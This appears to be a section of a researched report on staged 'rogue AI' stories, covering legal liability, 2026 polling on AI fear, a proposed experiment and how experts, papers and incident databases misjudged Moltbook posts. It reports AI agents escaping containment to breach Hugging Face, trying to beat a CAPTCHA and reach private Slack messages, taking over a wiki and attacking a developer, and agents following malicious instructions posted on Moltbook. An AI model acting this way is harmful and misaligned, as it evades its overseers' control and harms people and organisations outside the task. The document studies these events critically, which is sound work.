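An anonymous screenshot of a plotting agent usually breaks none of these rules. If its maker sells nothing, the FTC has no commercial practice to act against, and nobody has invested because of the screenshot. The US Constitution also protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, because a false statement does not lose protection merely for being false. For these reasons, the person who faked the McDonald's chatbot exchange was probably safe from legal action, and a joke that no reasonable consumer would believe carries even less legal risk.

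The 2015 robot protest is a harder case, because a company organised it to launch a dating app. The protesters hid who employed them but said nothing false about the app. Few people would choose a dating app because of a demonstration against robots, so the FTC would have struggled to show that the deception was material. In London, the same march might well have broken the ban on posing as non-commercial, which requires no such proof.

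SEC staff stated in February 2025 that typical memecoins, crypto tokens people buy mainly because of a joke or a trend, are not securities. Someone who bought a token because an agent had supposedly invented it may therefore lack the protection that Nate's investors had. Prosecutors could still charge a promoter with wire fraud, which covers lies told online to obtain money, but they would have to prove intent.

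A lawsuit also requires a defendant. The sponsor of the false Super Bowl advertisement and the people behind Lobsty Klawfman have stayed hidden. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) discusses who takes responsibility when an agent causes harm, using the attack on Scott Shambaugh as its example. The agent's operator came forward, but anonymously. To sue the operator for defamation, Shambaugh would first have to ask a court to make GitHub or another service hand over its records on the account, and the operator may not have given any of them a real name.

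## Measuring the effect on public belief

Courts and regulators mostly deal with people who lost money because of a stunt. A staged story can also change what people believe about AI, even if they never buy anything from whoever staged it. Commentators have strong opinions about the direction of that change, but nobody seems to have run a study that would show who is right.

### Four possible effects

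Stunts may make people more afraid of AI. To show this, researchers would need to compare two similar groups, only one of which had seen a staged story, and find that this group was more afraid. They would also need to measure its fear again after it learned that the story was staged, because fear that persists after the correction matters more than a scare that lasts a day.

Stunts may instead make people dismiss real warnings. Evidence for this would have to show that people who had seen an exposed stunt were less inclined to believe a later, genuine warning. A fall in general worry about AI wouldn't prove it, since someone can be calm about AI and still take a documented break-in seriously.

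Critics of talk about human extinction often argue that it distracts from harms such as job losses and biased software. If stunts about plotting agents do the same, people who see them should become less concerned about those harms. The stunts could also distract newsrooms and parliaments without changing public concern. To detect that, researchers would have to count articles and hearings.

Stunts may instead change beliefs very little. This is the hardest possibility to establish, because a small study that finds no effect may have missed one. To rule out every effect large enough to matter, a study needs a narrow margin of error.

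Several of these effects could occur at once and cancel out. If a stunt frightens people who never learn it was staged and makes those who do learn cynical, the national average may not move. The known example of such offsetting changes concerns political parties, not stunts. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in summer 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46%.

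### What the 2026 polls found

The polls closest to this subject date from September 2026. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. (Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives the sample as 1,202.) Quinnipiac's 33% is compatible with CBS's majority, because a person can worry about both dangers and still rank one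 first.

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% were "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. AP-NORC, which the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" from three answers on the pace of AI development.

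These figures can't show a change without earlier ones to compare them with. News of the Hugging Face intrusion broke in July, so polls from the first half of the year can serve as a baseline:

- For the pace of AI, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers 17–23 February, and YouGov (2026) has a figure for 9–11 May. Pew's sample was 5,119 adults, according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
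- For harm in daily life, Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's result from March.
- For extinction, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June.

| Belief | Before the July news | September | Same pollster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% in February, 71% in early May | 64% | No |
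| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% in March | 53% | Yes |
| AI could end humanity | 27% called it likely | 37% called the risk at least significant | No |

The question about daily life is the only one that the same pollster asked both before and after the summer, and the answers show no clear change. Two random samples of about 1,200 people can differ by four percentage points by chance, so the true figure may have risen slightly or fallen.

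The ten-point rise in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the June survey covered registered voters and the September one covered all adults. Calling a risk "significant" is also different from calling extinction likely.

The figures on pace look steady, but Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. These two polls therefore don't reliably show either that nothing had changed or that concern had dropped by ten points.

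Headlines can also make poll results seem to conflict. Quinnipiac described its result on daily life as "little changed". Days earlier, YouGov had published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), about a poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both can be right, because Quinnipiac asked about harm in everyday life and YouGov asked about risks in general.

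Landymore (2026) overstated the Politico poll further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Public First had asked people how large they thought the risk was, and someone can give a high number without being terrified. Jain's survey shows this gap clearly, since a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. Only 6% of voters did name it.

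### Why the polls cannot isolate stunts

Even if the September polls had shown a clear rise in fear, its cause would have been unclear, because too much else happened in the same few weeks. Landymore notes that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then called on AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Ortutay and Sanders add that President Trump opposed a slowdown because of competition with China, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.

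Worry about jobs is an even larger confounder. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79%. Both increases were larger among adults under 30, with the share expecting job losses rising from 62% to 75%. Fear for their careers would explain that pattern at least as well as stories about scheming agents would. The fear also predates the summer's incidents, since CBS News (2026) found in mid-May that most Americans, young and old, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

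Quinnipiac's figures could easily mislead a reader about which events changed public opinion. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes Moltbook and the launch of RentAHuman. It then stayed level until September, a period that includes the Hugging Face intrusion. Anyone who attributed each result to the most famous AI story of its period would conclude that Moltbook, a website full of doubtful screenshots, raised public concern, while the Hugging Face intrusion, a real attack by hundreds of agents, had no effect.

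The first rise more likely came from people becoming more negative about AI in general. During the same eleven months, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). An agent founding a religion on Moltbook is unlikely to have made people more worried about education.

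Some of the questions are also too broad to measure a stunt's effect. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" in a survey published in August. Respondents might have been thinking of a chatbot at work, a child's homework or an automated phone call.

People's fears can also be much older than any recent stunt. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator* and said "people relate to that". A poll cannot measure how much of his worry came from the trucks, the film or whatever he had read that month.

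Finally, many people never hear the story. If a stunt raised fear by ten points among those who saw it, and one adult in five saw it, the national figure would rise by two points. Two ordinary polls can differ by more than that by chance. A stunt could therefore have a substantial effect on its audience without a detectable change in any of the surveys above.

### Getting more out of existing surveys

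Pollsters could learn more by interviewing the same people repeatedly, because a change in the results then can't come from a new sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has such a panel. It questioned 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in the spring. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, so the answers would make a good baseline if Annenberg interviewed the same people again and asked which stories they had heard in the meantime.

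The Rutgers survey may already contain a useful comparison. It collected 5,154 responses between 5 July and 1 August, and OpenAI made its admission on 21 July. Comparing people who answered just before that date with people who answered just after it would come closer to isolating the effect of the news than comparing February with September does. However, an online survey that fills quotas may attract different people in its last week than in its first. The Hugging Face intrusion was also a real event, so the comparison would not directly measure the effect of a stunt. That would have required a survey in progress on the weekend of 31 January, when the Moltbook screenshots spread.

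### Whether people think it is marketing

The Politico poll has the closest thing to a direct question about stunts. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought these warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore calls the sceptics "a loud minority".

The question was about executives' warnings, not stories about agents, and a person could easily view the two differently. Someone might think that Altman is sincere and that the lobster religion was a joke, or that executives exaggerate but the police report about Hugging Face was real. The question's two answers also aren't mutually exclusive, because an executive can believe a warning and welcome its effect on the share price, as became clear in the argument over Anthropic's Mythos model.

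It is still surprising that so many people believe the warnings when so few trust the people giving them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people may find a seller who criticises the product more believable than one who praises it. But the two polls questioned different people, so they don't measure how many people both believe the warnings and distrust the leaders.

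None of these polls included a question about whether people thought rogue AI stories were marketing. A pollster could describe a specific episode and ask people whether they think it happened as reported, a company exaggerated it, or someone staged it. Asking about a real episode and a staged one in the same survey would show whether people can tell them apart, which matters more than how suspicious they are overall.

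### The Engagious focus groups

The best evidence that a rogue AI story can change minds comes from focus groups. Engagious, a research company, played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

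In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face intrusion. It reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the intrusion before, and many were horrified.

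This fits common sense, since an event is usually more persuasive than a prediction by someone with a product to sell. But the test can't show how much of the change the story caused, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive before they heard about the intrusion. The two rounds took place weeks apart while AI was in the news, and participants were not randomly assigned to the scripts.

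Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any dial scores, so readers can't judge what "sizable" means. The company was looking for a message in favour of safety rules that would work with both ideologies. It tested that message against an optimistic script that it described as full of weak arguments.

Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face intrusion three or four weeks after the news broke, even though it was one of the biggest AI stories of the year. They probably missed most Moltbook screenshots too, so any single stunt is likely to have only a small effect on public belief nationally.

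Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Changing people's beliefs about rogue AI may therefore have little effect on which laws they want.

The account that persuaded people in August was broadly true, but participants could not check it during the session, so a vivid made-up one might have persuaded them just as well. This is the main reason to think stunts could raise fear, although Engagious did not test a stunt.

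### Experiments on stories about AI risk

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to see news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses stayed high. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

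Hoes announced the result on X with the phrase "sci-fi doom", so she does not seem to have wanted it to reflect well on extinction fears. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objects to the phrase but points out that any bias she had would have worked against the finding. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

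The AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) fits this result. It found large majorities in both parties for keeping AI under human control, and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise that and protecting workers. People evidently don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out. Newspaper front pages and legislative hearing days are limited, though, and neither the experiments nor the poll can show whether a stunt uses them up. The headlines in the experiments were also general claims about AI, not stories about a particular agent, and nobody later told the participants that a story was fake.

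Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to find out what moves the public to act. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection with their own lives. Concern rose more when the message was about work, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or run campaigns, so they need messages that succeed, which gives them some incentive to be honest about which ones fail.

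This seems to conflict with Engagious, whose participants did come to take catastrophe seriously, but both studies favour concrete stories over abstract ones. The intrusion gave an abstract fear a date, a victim and a culprit. A good stunt has the same advantages, since a screenshot of an agent proposing a secret language is far more concrete than a chief executive's essay about the future.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) varied whether a text described an AI as a tool or as an agent with human qualities, and this changed how readers divided responsibility between the machine and the people behind it. The result supports critics of the word "rogue" who say it affects whom readers blame. But the text was about a painting sold at auction, and the experiment did not measure fear or belief in later warnings.

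### Corrections and false alarms

The best research on corrections did not study AI. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, gave more than 10,000 people corrections to politicians' claims on 52 issues and found no case in which a correction strengthened the false belief. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of misinformation and concluded that corrections reduce its influence but don't completely remove it. If stories about AI agents work the same way, exposing a stunt should reduce the fear it caused but not eliminate it. People were still sharing the Facebook "panic" story in 2021, which is consistent with that, although many of them had probably never seen a correction.

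Most research on false alarms is about weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. This is the strongest evidence for the crying-wolf effect because it measures casualties rather than what people told an interviewer. However, the study is observational, so the areas may have differed in other ways.

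Tornado warnings are also only loosely comparable to warnings about AI, because they come from one official service, while warnings about AI come from laboratories, victims, governments, campaigners and anonymous accounts. A resident who has sheltered for nothing three times has good reason to expect another false alarm. A reader who learns that an app developer's agent was advertising an app learns very little about whether Hugging Face tells the truth. People may still treat the sources as one, and an experiment could test whether they do.

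### The missing experiment

Researchers could test most of these possibilities at once by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would read a staged story as the public first saw it, and another would read the same story followed by the revelation that it was staged. A third would read about a real incident, and the last would read an article unrelated to AI. All four would answer questions straight afterwards. A week later, everyone would read the same genuine warning, such as a government institute's report of a new incident, and say whether they believed it and what they thought should happen.

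| Comparison | Possible effect it tests |
|---|---|
| Staged story against unrelated article, fear on the first day | Stunts raise fear |
| Staged story against exposed story, fear on the first day | Exposure removes the fear |
| Exposed story against unrelated article, belief in the later warning | Stunts make people dismiss real warnings |
| Staged story against unrelated article, concern about jobs and privacy | Stunts distract from other harms |
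| Staged story against real incident, all answers | A true story has a different effect from a false one |

The researchers could use existing material, such as one of the Moltbook screenshots about private channels, followed by Harlan Stewart's finding about the account behind it. For the real incident, the PocketOS deletion might work better than the Hugging Face incident because it is probably less well known. The texts would have to match in length and drama, or a difference between groups might only mean that one story was duller. It would also be safer to use several stories of each kind.

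The experiment needs more people than a normal poll. Suppose that half of the group with the unrelated article believes the genuine warning, and the researchers want to detect a change of five points. They accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that isn't there, and want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real five-point effect four times out of five. With *p* for the share in one group and *q* for the share in the other, the number needed in each group is:

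*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a change from 50% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group and 6,240 in all. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% requires the same number.

Some participants won't come back after a week. If a fifth drop out, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,950 people per group, or 7,800 in total. They would also have to check that the groups lost similar people, because those who felt tricked by the exposed story might be the most likely to leave. If they tested three main comparisons and tightened the 5% threshold to account for the extra tests, each group would need about 2,080 people after dropouts.

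Engagious's results suggest that conservatives and liberals may react differently, but testing whether an effect is five points larger in one half of the sample than in the other takes about four times as many people, roughly 25,000.

Measuring belief in one genuine warning is not quite enough to judge the outcome, because people who have seen a stunt exposed might become more careful or might simply stop believing anything. The second session should therefore also include a bogus warning, with the order of the two randomised. For example, if the exposure lowered belief in the bogus warning from 50% to 30% but left belief in the genuine one at 50%, readers would have learned to tell the difference. If belief in both fell to 30%, readers would be less likely to believe a bogus warning but also more likely to dismiss a genuine one.

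An ethics board would probably object to leaving a quarter of the participants believing a false story for a week. The researchers could shorten the gap to a day or two, but they would then learn less about whether the effect lasts. They would have to tell everyone the truth at the end. The study would also measure only the effect of reading one story, whereas people who follow AI on social media may see dozens in a year. Repeated exposure could have a larger effect, or people could get used to such stories.

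The required sample grows steeply as the effect shrinks. Detecting a change of two percentage points, from 50% to 52%, would take about 9,800 people in each group. If a single stunt changes its readers' beliefs by less than that, even an experiment this large would probably miss it.

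## How experts and the research record are misled

Readers who can't check a story about AI agents themselves often rely on specialists. In 2026, specialists also misjudged some of these stories, sometimes believing too much and sometimes dismissing too much. Some of the same mistakes went into research papers and AI incident databases, which other people then cite as evidence.

### What experts said about Moltbook

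Karpathy shared the post about private spaces, whose authorship is still in doubt, and called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently ("takeoff" means a sudden, rapid rise in AI ability). But by Monday 2 February he had called the site "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers, in a post quoted in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026). He had tried it on an isolated machine and wrote that he was scared "even then".

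Karpathy withdrew only part of his remarks, although Futurism presents him as walking them back. He conceded that the site was full of spam and scams, and that people had faked or explicitly prompted many of the posts. He also wrote that he was not overhyping large networks of agents "in principle", because nobody had connected so many capable ones before. He put the number of agents at 150,000, which dates the post to the first weekend, probably before Wiz published its findings. That was Moltbook's own count, so the exposures soon weakened the part of his argument he had kept.

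Elon Musk went further. When a board member of a cryptocurrency company wrote "We're in the singularity", meaning the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, Musk replied "Yeah", according to Fortune (2026). The next day he called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". The Daily Dot notes that he was quoting a long post by Karpathy. The post's length and date suggest that it was the "dumpster fire" post, which warned about scams. Musk does not seem to have revised his remark since.

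Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more careful case in Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026). He considered Moltbook the first "agent ecology" to combine large scale with the messiness of the real world, and asked what would happen when agents began paying people to do tasks. RentAHuman launched at about the same time to let agents do this, but most of its customers were people. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, titled an issue of its newsletter *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, which is accurate only if the posts were AI behaviour.

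Some sceptics overcorrected. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, wrote that "everything about Moltbook is hype". They argued that a chatbot trained on Reddit will produce Reddit-like replies to Reddit-like text, and that readers project intelligence onto the result. This explains the style well, but they also acknowledged that nobody knows how much of the text came from models replying to one another. Roytburg wrote that Wiz had found the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all", although Wiz had counted the agents' owners and had not measured autonomy.

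Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, did better by asking what the software could access. Before Wiz published anything, he warned that people were giving insecure agents full access to their passwords and files. His warning applied whether people or agents were writing the posts on Moltbook, because an agent that reads a malicious instruction there may follow it in either case.

### Scott Alexander's test

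Muldowney and colleagues describe the conversations on Moltbook as interactive fiction "at best". Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that whether an agent is role-playing matters less than whether its posts have real causes and effects.

Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency website. To look for real causes, Alexander would ask whether the agent is working on such a site, and whether it complains more when the project has more bugs or its owner keeps changing the requirements. If the agent avoids the crypto site when its owner later offers it a choice between one and an online shop, "annoyed" is a fair summary of its state, and nobody has to settle whether it feels anything.

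He imagines an agents' religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath. The rule would have a real effect if the agents also stopped using tools in their ordinary work and a programmer's project fell behind one day a week. He compares such agents to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he raises a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, which harms the town even if he is only acting.

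Most of what Alexander found on Moltbook did badly on this test. One agent thanked another for a new way of working and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software design. Alexander took this for a real effect until he remembered that agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks. Other agents scheduled a strike for 1 March, and he wrote that even a small one would make him take the site more seriously. He did find one idea that had spread. Eudaemon_0 adopted *ikhlas*, an Islamic concept of sincerity, apparently from another agent that reminded its owner of prayer times, and then mentioned the concept all over the site.

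The test counters the claim that role-play is harmless, but it is a poor way to detect a stunt, because an owner's order to attack somebody is a real cause and the attack has real effects. MJ Rathbun's post affected Scott Shambaugh whether or not the operator had asked for it. Outsiders can also seldom check what caused an agent's behaviour, because they would need the owner's records of its other work.

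### Specialists who dismissed the escapes

Some security specialists made the opposite mistake about the escapes of summer 2026. Later evidence has most undermined Kolochenko's suggestion that at least some of them belonged to a "well-orchestrated marketing campaign". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, a record of the Hugging Face intrusion, lists evidence that came out after he spoke. On 25 September, researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the agents' actions. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. They also tried to get past a CAPTCHA with another AI model's help, and to reach Hugging Face's private messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

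OpenAI replied that the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. A marketing department would have had little reason to leave such details for outsiders to publish two months later.

The same record links to a New York Times article about two OpenAI employees who warned top executives about security months before the intrusion and were ignored. That supports Hutchins's charge of carelessness. Kolochenko was also right that the isolation was poor, but poor isolation is not evidence about the company's motive.

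Karpathy's expertise had a similar limit, because knowing how language models work does not help much in judging who was behind a screenshot. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications, found out more by looking up the accounts.

### Moltbook in research papers

Researchers began downloading Moltbook posts within days of its launch, and had to decide whose behaviour the posts recorded. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to see how agents respond when others share risky instructions. They call Moltbook an "agent-only" network and say they are studying how agents regulate one another without human participants or centralised moderation. People could post there, though, and Moltbook's staff removed the post that Wiz had altered. The study can still show how often risky instructions appear, but any replies that owners prompted are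 not evidence that agents enforce norms by themselves.

10a Labs handled the problem better in *When Agents Talk*, at least for its security findings. It classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful, and argues that a malicious instruction is dangerous whether a person or an agent posted it. This is correct for the risk to agents that read the posts, but the percentage is a worse guide to what agents are inclined to write. Most of the harmful posts were in a "manipulative" category that included anti-human rhetoric, and 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad. Only 1.48% of all posts were explicitly malicious.

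The study is less careful when it suggests that agents "may organically gravitate" towards questions of identity. It bases this on the topics of posts with more than 50 comments. But much of the early commenting came from the four accounts that Li attributed to one person, so a high comment count could reflect a single script.

The suggestion may still be true. Platformer points out that Claude, the model behind many Moltbook agents, is known to drift into discussing consciousness when it talks to copies of itself. Alexander also connected his own agent to the site, and it wrote posts much like the others. Both are better evidence than comment counts, because somebody knew what the models had been told.

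Lewis chose three agents from a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, and so avoided making claims about the whole site. Lewis concludes that the three agents could describe their own design, draw inferences from it and act on those inferences. Lewis also finds that agents reused human culture as a technical tool, for example by adapting the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet Muhammad to vet software. Lewis says that the agents' machine signatures "rule out human puppeteering". This is too strong, because an owner could still have suggested the religious theme, though Lewis's argument does allow for ideas that came from users.

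| Conclusion | Study | Does it depend on who directed the posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that read Moltbook meet malicious instructions | 10a Labs | No |
| A few accounts can flood the site, with about 5,000 posts in one minute | 10a Labs | No |
| Agents are drawn to questions about identity | 10a Labs | Yes |
| Agents regulate one another without people | Manik and Wang | Yes |
| Agents can reason about their own design | Lewis | Partly, since an owner may have supplied the reasoning |
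| Agents choose to reuse human culture | Lewis | Yes, if "choose" means without a person's suggestion |

Studies of human influence on agents can also lead readers to overstate that influence. beSpacific's *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* includes a summary of an analysis by Jing Wang, who found that agents hardly changed through contact with others and that their initial prompts and underlying models drove their behaviour. The summary concludes that Moltbook is "largely humans operating at a massive scale through AI proxies". But an owner writes only the prompt, so behaviour that comes from the model should not be attributed to the owner.

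### Ten entries for one intrusion

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI so that researchers and governments can look for patterns. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software does most of the work:

1. A news service groups articles that seem to describe the same event.
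2. Language models classify each event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (potential harm) or unrelated, then do the same for its individual articles. If the two disagree, the most common label among the articles wins.
3. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, which the system picks by how highly their outlets rank.
4. A model compares the summary with the ten most similar entries and decides whether the event is new.

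None of these steps tests whether the story is true, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the information. Majority voting does not filter out a hoax that several outlets have copied from one another, because their articles will all get the same label. The monitor also adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that articles published after that are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

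The Hugging Face intrusion stayed in the news for months, and at least ten of the monitor's entries cover it wholly or partly. Seven have these dates:

- 20 July: *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, before anyone had named OpenAI.
- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, after OpenAI's admission.
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, which adds the dates of the attack and the FBI's involvement.
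- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, which adds Modal.
- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, on how the agents communicated.
- 19 August: *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, on OpenAI's two-week pause.
- 6 September: *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, which joins the wiki takeover to the earlier attack.

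Two more entries, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, cover what became public in late July about other victims. The tenth, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, followed Alabama's inquiry. It also combines the separate incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into one, which is the opposite mistake.

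Duplicates matter most when an analyst counts a rare kind of event. Suppose five AI systems escaped during one summer, and the monitor had one entry for each of four escapes and ten for the fifth. The analyst would count 14 escapes, nearly three times the true number, and 71% of the entries would describe the same one. The total would depend partly on how long journalists kept covering each escape.

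The entries on Moltbook show how an unverified story can be recorded as fact. On 30 January, OECD's *Security and Autonomy Risks Emerge on AI-Only Social Network Moltbook* (2026) noted that nobody had yet reported an incident. A day later, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents on Moltbook Cause Security and Social Harms* (2026) recorded that more than 100,000 autonomous agents had interacted "without human oversight", and that this had led to scams, political manipulation and unauthorised control of devices. The model's justification for the label rests partly on the agents being "explicitly described as autonomous", which treats the journalists' adjective as a fact, and the entry carries no correction.

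The OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026), from the same day, lists Musk among the experts who "warned of rampant scams". Karpathy had warned of them, but Musk had instead announced the singularity. Every summary is labelled "AI-generated" and has a note saying that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a researcher who downloads only the counts could easily miss both.

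### How the AI Incident Database handles corrections

The AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, has one record for the Hugging Face intrusion, with 12 reports attached. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to add a later article, lawsuit or correction to the existing record. Alabama's investigation would therefore not count as a new incident. Editors may still keep one record for a campaign and others for distinct events within it, so the records are not a simple count of incidents. Atherton and McGregor also warn against using them to compare the safety of AI systems without knowing how widely people use each one.

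Under the guide, if later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should also stop adding the story or revise the record to show the doubt. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, they may reclassify or remove the record. The OECD's methodology describes no such procedure, and its models write each summary once, when they add the entry.

Under these rules, an editor would probably remove a fabricated agent story. A directed episode that harmed someone could stay in the database as misuse, with the operator listed as the person who deployed the system. An experiment that harmed nobody outside the laboratory would normally count as an "issue", the database's term for a possible harm that has not happened. Under the guide, editors should also not treat the marketing label "agent" as evidence of what a system did.

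The AI Incident Database's choice of Moltbook story was more cautious than the OECD's. Its *Incident 1364* covers Moltbook's exposed database, which Wiz had tested, and uses the word "allegedly". Its entry on MJ Rathbun is less complete. The entry notes that nobody had identified the operator, but leaves out the operator's later anonymous statement, which is the main evidence about how much the agent did alone.

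Careful editing can't remove all doubt about AI incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that uncertainty about causes, harm and technical details is unavoidable.

### Better records

Operators could make these cases easier to settle by keeping a timestamped log of every instruction they send and every action the agent takes. On the day of an incident, they could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The fingerprint would not prove that the log was complete, but it would stop an operator from quietly rewriting the log after a story went viral. Logs can contain passwords and private messages, so showing them to an outside investigator, as OpenAI did with METR, may be safer than publishing them.

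Prompts and configuration files are shorter and easier to publish. They should come with their revision history, which MJ Rathbun's operator did not release.

People who share or study an agent's posts should also state how much a person directed them. Labelling posts "real" or "fake" won't work because, as Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak told Fortune (2026), there is "no definition for an authentic AI". Labels could instead follow the range of instructions Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. An owner may supply the exact words, name a topic or let the agent choose what to post about. Researchers would need a fourth label, "unknown", for most of Moltbook. They could then check whether a finding still holds without the posts that a person dictated.

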